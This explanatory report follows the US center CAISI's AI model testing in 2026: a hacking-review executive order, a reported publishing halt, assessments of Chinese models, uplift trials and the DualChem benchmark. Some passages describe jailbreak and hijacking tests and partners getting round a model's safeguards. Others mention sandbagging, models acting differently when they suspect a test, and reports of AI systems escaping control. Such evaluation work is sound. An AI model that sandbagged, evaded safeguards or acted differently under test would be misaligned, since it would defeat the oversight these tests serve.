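Much of the concern was about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The Wilson Center reports that Anthropic's leaders described it to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public at first. It gave the model to a limited group of companies and organizations so they could look for security flaws, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

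CAISI had no stable leadership during this period. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the center hired a director in April who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. MeriTalk counted his departure as the second change of leadership in three months, which would put it around July. There has been no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is also acting director of CAISI.

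In early May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit their models to CAISI for national-security testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, so CAISI now had agreements with five major American developers.

Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported the following week that the press release was gone. It cited a Washington Post source who said the reason was sensitivities within the White House. In December, NIST's list of CAISI news still had no entry for the agreements, though nothing in the public record suggests that any of the three companies withdrew.

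### How the June 2 order works

Trump had planned to sign an executive order in May on reviewing frontier models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he postponed the ceremony because he worried the order could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a revised version on June 2, less than two weeks later.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

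The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review with these steps:

1. The government tests models' advanced hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that specializes in codebreaking and electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
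2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. Since the benchmarks are classified, the developer may have no other reliable way to find out.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the model from theft, including by its own staff, and keep the developer's secrets.
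4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though many summaries described them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 and to the public on October 15, the government could start testing it on August 2, 74 days before the public gets it. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offers access for two days would still be following the order.

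The order divides the work among several agencies:

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) | The National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the director of NIST |
| Decide which models are covered | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials |
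| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director has a say in designing the review but is not among those the NSA director must consult about which models it covers. The lead agencies may bring in others "as appropriate", so they could ask CAISI to help build or run tests, but they don't have to.

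CAISI still leads unclassified national-security evaluations, which NIST says cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. The new review covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered model, so CAISI's agreements would be the main way for the government to examine it before release. For hacking, a developer could face two government reviews, one classified and one unclassified.

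### Whether the review is really voluntary

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require licensing or preclearance. If the NSA finds that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the order gives it no power to stop the release. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

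Lawyers at Ropes & Gray were less sure that the word "voluntary" settled the matter. Their *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the classified benchmarks and the government-run review period as significant new mechanisms. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release, which overlooks the agreements CAISI had just signed.

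The government also has powers outside the order. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily used export controls in June to limit foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, after some of the company's partners found ways around the model's safeguards. Earlier in the year, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer can legally decline the review, but it may not want to refuse a government that can restrict its sales in other ways.

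### The reported order to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That same week, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards.

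The dispute was also about who should do the testing. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department was now one of three in charge of the review. Some officials thought Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

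The instruction applied only to publishing. The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. CAISI's later publications include test results for new American models, which suggests that testing continued.

### The model assessments of 2026

CAISI's last assessment before the reported halt came out on May 1 and covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

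On July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI had completed the assessment on July 8 (CAISI, 2026). It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when the model came out in June. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench, CAISI's private software-rewriting test, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

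GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI cautioned that anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, so these results measure only how easily the model can be misused through prompts.

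GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. Attacks that an automated system developed specifically for each model were more successful. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other downloadable models, but fewer than the American models.

The third assessment covered Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on July 16. CAISI and the British institute jointly tested the model's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and updated it on August 12. Network defenders could therefore learn something about the model before anyone could download it.

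One test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps. These are the averages:

| Model | Steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is wide: about 2% to 40% for Kimi K3 and 40% to 89% for the best American model. The American lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

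If Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access.

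The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench rose from 21.4% in CAISI's assessment to 24% in the joint one, published six days later. The gap is almost three times CAISI's reported standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two institutes may have used different settings. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that Kimi K3, at 32%, was better at this task, but a sentence explaining it would have helped other evaluators reproduce the result.

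### What stopped and what continued

In the Associated Press story, CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. The public record shows the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event or publication |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
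| August 14 or later | Item on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model |
| After the September 29 change of name | Guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while training and testing AI |
| November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

CAISI kept issuing guidance. If it paused its assessments of Chinese models, it had resumed them by mid-July. As of August 27, the Wilson Center saw these assessments as evidence of an active evaluation program, not just a single report.

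The halt seems to have applied to separate reports on the leading American models, but CAISI had not been publishing these regularly before June. NIST's list includes a joint test of a model before its release, which the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran with its British counterpart. The list shows no similar report on an American model since the center became CAISI in June 2025. It may be incomplete, but it suggests that the halt prevented future reports more than it ended an established series.

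Scores for American models still appeared because CAISI used those models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview, the early version of the model behind much of the concern, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. CAISI tested versions unavailable to the public, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, which shows that OpenAI and Anthropic were still cooperating.

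The joint assessment of Kimi K3 disclosed less. Its text gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. This could reflect the halt or just a decision to keep a preliminary report short.

One plausible reason to treat Chinese models differently is that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it, so CAISI reveals little by publishing its results. Publishing results for an unreleased American model would reveal more, because only the developer and its chosen testers know what it can do. Publishing about Chinese models also suits an administration that wants to show that American AI is ahead.

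The Associated Press may also have been describing only November. NIST's list has no model assessments after the item on GLM-5.3, so CAISI may have stopped publishing them again in the autumn. Still, it is most accurate to say that CAISI has published no separate reports on new American models, but has continued to issue guidance and, at least into August, assessments of Chinese models.

### The unpublished framework

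Agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August, around the deadline in Trump's order. On August 7, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, even though many details were confidential. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

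The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Later that autumn, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group refusing to release key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, who had reportedly helped stop CAISI's publications, runs that office.

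The public can read the June order but not the rules that agencies wrote to carry it out. Outsiders don't know which developers take part, how much of the 30 days they give the government, or what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. Some of the framework may be properly secret, since the law allows agencies to withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. But a list of deadlines and responsibilities probably wouldn't help an attacker, so the White House could publish those parts and black out the threshold and the tests.

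### Arguments over secrecy

One argument for secrecy is that published test results can be misused. If CAISI reports that one model is much better than others at writing exploits, criminals learn which model to steal, rent or jailbreak. A detailed report could also reveal a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw. Withholding the report gives developers and the Treasury's new clearinghouse time to fix such problems.

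Classified benchmarks should also be less prone to contamination than public ones, and developers may share more with the government if they know competitors won't use the results in advertisements.

The main drawback of confidentiality is that other evaluators can't find mistakes in the tests or learn from them. In 2025, for example, CAISI found a loophole in its private hacking benchmark, and only other evaluators' transcripts allowed it to discover that it had been running a software test under different conditions from theirs. The NSA's benchmarks could contain similar errors, and far fewer people could notice them. A flawed test could put a harmless model in the "covered" group or leave out a dangerous one.

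Published results also let evaluators check one another's conclusions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in the British institute's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks on average and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. On CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark, they scored 70.5% and 65.6% respectively, a gap small enough to be chance. The two institutes therefore found the models close on this kind of challenge, even though they used different tasks. Mythos Preview's large lead on ExploitBench suggests a more specific advantage in writing exploits, which a reader of only one set of results could have missed.

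Britain has kept publishing. In July, after the reported American halt, its institute released its first public analysis of how far the best downloadable models trail closed ones at hacking. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap had shrunk that year. Publishing this finding makes it much more useful, because companies and hospitals can use it to decide how quickly to improve their defenses.

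The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. The comparison supports publishing scores, because buyers need independent information. But publishing everything would carry a risk that crash-test reports don't, because a transcript of a successful hack could help someone repeat it.

Each side has a good case, but for different kinds of information. Exploits, jailbreak prompts and dangerous biology questions should stay secret, at least until someone has fixed the underlying problem. Overall scores, descriptions of methods and margins of error are much less useful to attackers and very useful to other evaluators. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 already followed this approach. It gave named scores and described each test but did not include the biology questions.

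In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. CAISI had already released its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments by then, which supports the view that the missing reports were about other models. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

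### Money, staff and a basis in law

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP's earlier estimate of about $15 million may include other funding. Both figures are far below the $84 million a year that IFP thought the AI Action Plan would require.

No current staff count appears to be public. The Associated Press describes the center as "tiny" and reports that staff have left. Losing even a few people could matter because few experts know how to test for biological or hacking risks. The acting director also runs the rest of NIST, and so has limited time to recruit replacements or argue for more money.

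CAISI is also still not established by law. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators has revived an effort to write the center into law and to create standards and testbeds for the national laboratories, but as far as the public record shows, Congress had not passed such a bill by early December. A law could give CAISI a fixed mission, make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to close or redirect it, and require it to publish certain results. Congress would still have to fund the center separately.

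### Closer ties to the White House

By November, the White House's influence over CAISI had reportedly grown. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account is the only public evidence for the arrangement, and no one has reported the White House changing a test result.

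Critics worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. A finding that a popular American model helps people make weapons could embarrass both its developer and an administration that promotes American AI. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal for an independent evaluation clearinghouse, told the Associated Press that the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy for the public's benefit.

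CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president appoints, so it was never strictly independent of the president. In 2025, Lutnick made much stronger claims about the DeepSeek evaluation than CAISI's researchers did. Readers could spot the difference because CAISI had published the full report. If the results are secret, readers can't tell whether an official has exaggerated them or left something out. White House control is therefore a bigger risk when CAISI doesn't publish.

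Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that such ties could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. Their argument is reasonable because CAISI can't order developers to do anything. A company can easily ignore a warning from a small office in NIST, but it might delay a release if the same warning came from the White House. The White House also influences the budget requests that go to Congress.

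The limited evidence so far favors the critics. The announcement of the May agreements disappeared from the web, reportedly because of sensitivities within the White House, and administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. There is no public sign that CAISI has received more money in return. It may have gained influence in private, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

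Trump has given the White House a larger role in AI in other ways. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. As of November 8, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were following the pact. CAISI would be an obvious choice for this work because it already has testing agreements with major developers, but it would need more staff and permission to report violations publicly.

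## Autumn 2026: measuring how much AI helps a user, and a chemistry benchmark

On November 24, 2026, NIST released SP 2400-801, CAISI's draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The public has 90 days to comment, until February 22, 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmarks.

AI 800-2 doesn't cover uplift studies. The new draft begins to fill that gap, but NIST will not have a final version before late February 2027. Evaluators could use guidance on designing these studies. In February 2026, one group of researchers reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems, while another found no significant benefit in a laboratory. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups designed their studies.

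### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark tests a model by itself, but the danger depends on what a person achieves with the model. Even if a model can give correct instructions for a laboratory procedure, its user may fail by not knowing what to ask, not recognizing a bad answer, or mishandling the sample. A model that can't finish a task alone may still help its user by explaining the one step they were stuck on.

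Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Scale AI ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley.

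The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so a benchmark would have overstated what these users could achieve. A computer-based study may also overstate uplift in the laboratory, because novices can answer a written problem by copying what the model tells them but can't do laboratory work that way.

The result also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose 5% of people can do a task from memory, 15% can do it with the internet, and 20% can do it with the internet and an AI model. The uplift is 15 percentage points compared with people working from memory, but only 5 compared with people using the internet, which an attacker would have anyway.

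Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. AI doubles the success rate if it raises it from 10% to 20% or from 1% to 2%, but among 1,000 people attempting the task, the first increase means 100 more successes and the second means ten. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rates with and without AI, and not just say that AI made people "twice as likely" to succeed.

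### How many people a study needs

An evaluator can run a model thousands of times on a benchmark, but each participant in an uplift study requires time and money. Uplift studies are therefore usually small, so chance can easily hide a real effect.

Suppose a trial has 76 people with AI and 76 without, and that 20% of the AI group and 10% of the other group succeed. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 times the square root of

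(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 76) + (0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 76)

which comes to 11.2 percentage points. The interval for the uplift runs from about −1 to +21 points. The AI may have tripled people's chances or done nothing at all, and the researchers would have to report that they found no significant difference.

If the true rates are 10% and 20%, a trial of this size has only about a 41% chance of producing a significant result. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power and usually want it to be at least 80%, which in this case takes about 200 people per group. The number depends heavily on how hard the task is:

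| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |

AI doubles the success rate in every row, but when success is rare, researchers have few successes to count. This is a serious problem for testing weapons risks, because hardly any novices can do the most worrying tasks.

Researchers can learn more from a small study by recording how far each person got, not just whether they finished. Someone who completes six of seven steps has shown more ability than someone who never started, though both failed. But a person who gets further and still fails hasn't made anything dangerous. Evaluators should decide before the study how much weight to give partial progress, or they may be tempted to count it only when it supports the conclusion they expected.

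They can also have each person do some tasks with AI and others without it, so that differences in skill between people matter less. This works well for short written questions but badly for a long laboratory course, because people can't unlearn what the AI taught them in the first half.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps people do biology in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday on up to five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.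 Together, these tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The random numbers came from NIST's public Randomness Beacon, which lets outsiders check that the assignment wasn't rigged. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial was closer to a test of what the models could do than of what the public could get from them.

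The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more interesting one afterward. That outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

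| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

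Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while the experts and forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. Both groups overestimated how often beginners would succeed. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

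The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Their success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, though the formula from the worked example gives a 95% interval from about −2 to +29 points. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was statistically significant. But this was one of eight comparisons (four tasks, each in two sets of participants), so one could easily look significant by chance. The researchers also used a test that looks only for a benefit from AI, and a benefit reaches significance more easily on that test than on one that looks for a difference in either direction.

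AI also seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it needs confirmation from another trial. Still, the estimate suggests that, for these models and users, AI is unlikely to make success more than 2.6 times as likely on average. This is more useful to policymakers than knowing only that the trial found no significant difference.

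The chat records help explain why AI didn't help more. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But for assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. AI users sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

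Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Developers could benefit from a finding of little uplift. But the funders had no authority over the design, and registering the outcome in advance and grading the samples blind would have made it hard to bias the result.

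### Why newer models might give a different result

By December 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. The newest were GPT-5, which participants could use only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they could use only in the final week.

Newer models could help most with the DNA task, because better models and software can fix mistakes such as wrong sequences. Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a specialized system released after their trial that makes far fewer errors in analyzing sequences. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), a study for the research organization RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about new models, and that the models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

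Users may also get better at working with the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though the work included judging whether cells looked healthy. People who used the models more were no more likely to grow cells successfully, so skill in asking may matter more than frequency of use. Practice could improve that skill, and tools that automate parts of the laboratory work could make it less important.

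Even with much better models, beginners will still have to learn to keep samples sterile, and a video may teach that better than written advice. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a simplified DNA task, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It is therefore hard to predict how much the uplift would grow as models improve. The null result is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

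Repeating the trial for every new model isn't practical. Participants each attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, about 22,600 hours across all participants, and a trial with 200 people per group would take about 59,000 hours. The results appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. An eight-week trial wouldn't fit even in the 30 days that Trump's June order allows the government for testing a model's hacking abilities.

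It would be better to run occasional laboratory trials and use them to find out which cheap tests predict the results. If people's success in the laboratory rises with a model's score on a troubleshooting test, evaluators can rely more on that test between trials. One large trial with no clear effect isn't enough to establish such a link.

NIST could use SP 2400-801 to get evaluators to agree on common tasks, comparison groups and outcomes, which is a natural job for a standards agency. Evaluators can combine the results of separate trials only if the trials measure the same thing. Three trials with 70 people per group are each too small to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but together they would have 210 people per group, which is enough.

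### DualChem, a test of chemistry questions with two uses

On October 28, 2026, four weeks before NIST released its draft, Scale AI announced DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry that could support either legitimate research or harmful activity, including designing molecules, purifying products and managing information. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them.

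Safety benchmarks often consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without understanding any chemistry. DualChem's questions are ones a graduate student might reasonably ask. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said a question might be about how to synthesize a protein. The same process could make something useful or something harmful.

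Scale used DualChem to test more than 30 frontier models, and also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry:

| What Scale measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How accurately models answered | About 50% on average, and about 67% for the best models |
| How accurately people answered | About 32% without a model and about 48% with one |
| Whether models refused questions that they recognized as risky | Usually not, and recognizing a risk had only a weak link with refusing |
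| Whether models judged the severity of the risk as experts did | Only weak agreement |

The accuracy scores are hard to interpret by themselves. A high score means that a model is useful to chemists but could also help someone with bad intentions. A low score could mean that the model doesn't know the answer or refused to give it, so evaluators should always report refusals alongside accuracy.

The comparison between people with and without a model is the most direct evidence of uplift. The gain of 16 percentage points means that people with a model answered about one and a half times as many questions correctly as those without one. The participants had chemistry degrees, so the result shows how much a model helps people with training, not complete beginners. They also answered questions instead of doing laboratory work, and the biology trial is a good reason not to assume that better answers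 lead to better laboratory work.

With a model's help, these chemistry graduates scored about the same as the average model did alone, and well below the best models. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that people often fail to get the most out of a model. Sehwag's announcement, which summarizes a longer paper, omits the number of participants, the margin of error, and whether people without a model could search the internet, so the size of the uplift is hard to compare with the biology results.

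Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and offered little benefit, but found no such pattern. In the announcement, Sehwag concluded that refusals alone may not be enough to handle dual-use questions.

That seems right, but answering a risky question isn't always a mistake. A model that refused every question with a conceivable bad use would be of little use to chemists. The weak agreement with experts about severity is more worrying than the low refusal rate, because a model that can't identify the most dangerous questions can't refuse only those.

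### What CAISI contributed, and what Scale stands to gain

Scale signed the agreement with CAISI in February 2025, five months before the AI Action Plan, so the work did not start with the plan. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that Scale had asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and that the government chose chemistry. According to Sehwag, CAISI and other government experts then helped decide what the benchmark should cover and how to classify the questions.

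This is a sensible way to divide the work. Government experts know more than a company does about which chemical threats matter, and a center with CAISI's budget would struggle to pay enough chemists to write and review 600 questions. The arrangement also lets CAISI influence testing without publishing its own results.

Scale has a commercial interest in how people read the results. It sells testing to governments and companies, and its announcement of DualChem ends with an invitation to talk to its experts. If agencies conclude that models are risky and that refusals aren't enough, they have a reason to buy more tests. Scale also sells AI training data, so some of the developers whose models it tests may be customers it may not want to embarrass.

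These interests conflict with each other, and there is no public evidence that Scale altered the results. They are a better reason to be careful with Scale's interpretation than to reject its numbers. For example, Sehwag describes the uplift as "a meaningful capability gap with potential real-world implications", but a written test can't show whether people would succeed in a laboratory. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. The first benchmark took 20 months after the agreement was signed, though later ones might go faster.

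Fenkell also said that Scale had kept the test data private so that models could not learn it. As with NIST's testbed, outsiders therefore can't check the answer key. If Scale sent the questions through developers' online services, it has to trust those developers not to train on them.

CAISI is well placed to check DualChem because it helped plan the benchmark and has no product to sell. With access to the questions, it could rerun the test on a few models, publish whether its scores match Scale's, and have government chemists review a random sample of the answers, all without revealing any questions.

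## How the work compares with what frontier-risk testing needs

DualChem tests only for chemical risks, and only with written questions. Frontier-risk testing needs much more than that. There is no official list of requirements, but nine needs recur in publications by Anthropic, the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and UK AISI.

UK AISI is the most useful comparison for CAISI. Both began in 2023 as government testing centers, and both depend on developers' cooperation. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It should produce more than CAISI because its budget is about eight times as large, so it is fairer to compare which risks each has chosen to test and write about.

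NIST has made something public on most of the nine needs but has not met any of them in full:

| Need | Public NIST work | Met? | What outsiders can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release, with safeguards off | Testing agreements; some scores for American models with safeguards off | In part | Which models CAISI gets, and how early |
| Strong elicitation | Drafts AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 | In part | How hard CAISI pushes unreleased models |
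| Classified knowledge of threats | None, since CAISI's evaluations are unclassified | Not at all | What the NSA's hacking tests cover |
| Trials with people | Draft SP 2400-801 | In part | Whether agencies have run any |
| Tests for loss of human control | Work on responding to incidents | Not at all | Whether CAISI runs such tests |
| Results that hold when a model suspects a test | AI 800-4 names the problem | Not at all | Whether CAISI measures it |
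| Agreed thresholds for action | General advice in the unfinished AI 800-1 | Barely | The NSA's threshold for covered models |
| Speed | Quick assessments of Chinese models | In part | How long tests before release take |
| Independence | A testbed that promises to publish every score | In part | How far the White House influences CAISI |

### Access, elicitation and classified knowledge

Testers need access to a model before its release and with its safeguards off. When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have answered, and an attacker who steals the model or finds a jailbreak can get past the refusal. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes tests before and after release. For one hacking test in 2026, UK AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the safeguards the company adds to its generally available models.

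CAISI had similar access when it compared GLM-5.2 with American models, so CAISI comes close to meeting this need. But neither institute can require developers to give it access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The UK institute did get a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

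Private evaluators may see even less. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument from the report alone. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and expected future reviews to have different terms.

Elicitation is harder when a model may be "sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires elicitation methods that minimize the risk of deception during a test, including sandbagging. CAISI's advice in AI 800-2 on getting the best performance mainly helps with ordinary causes of a low score, such as a poor prompt or too few attempts. A better prompt may not help when a model is sandbagging.

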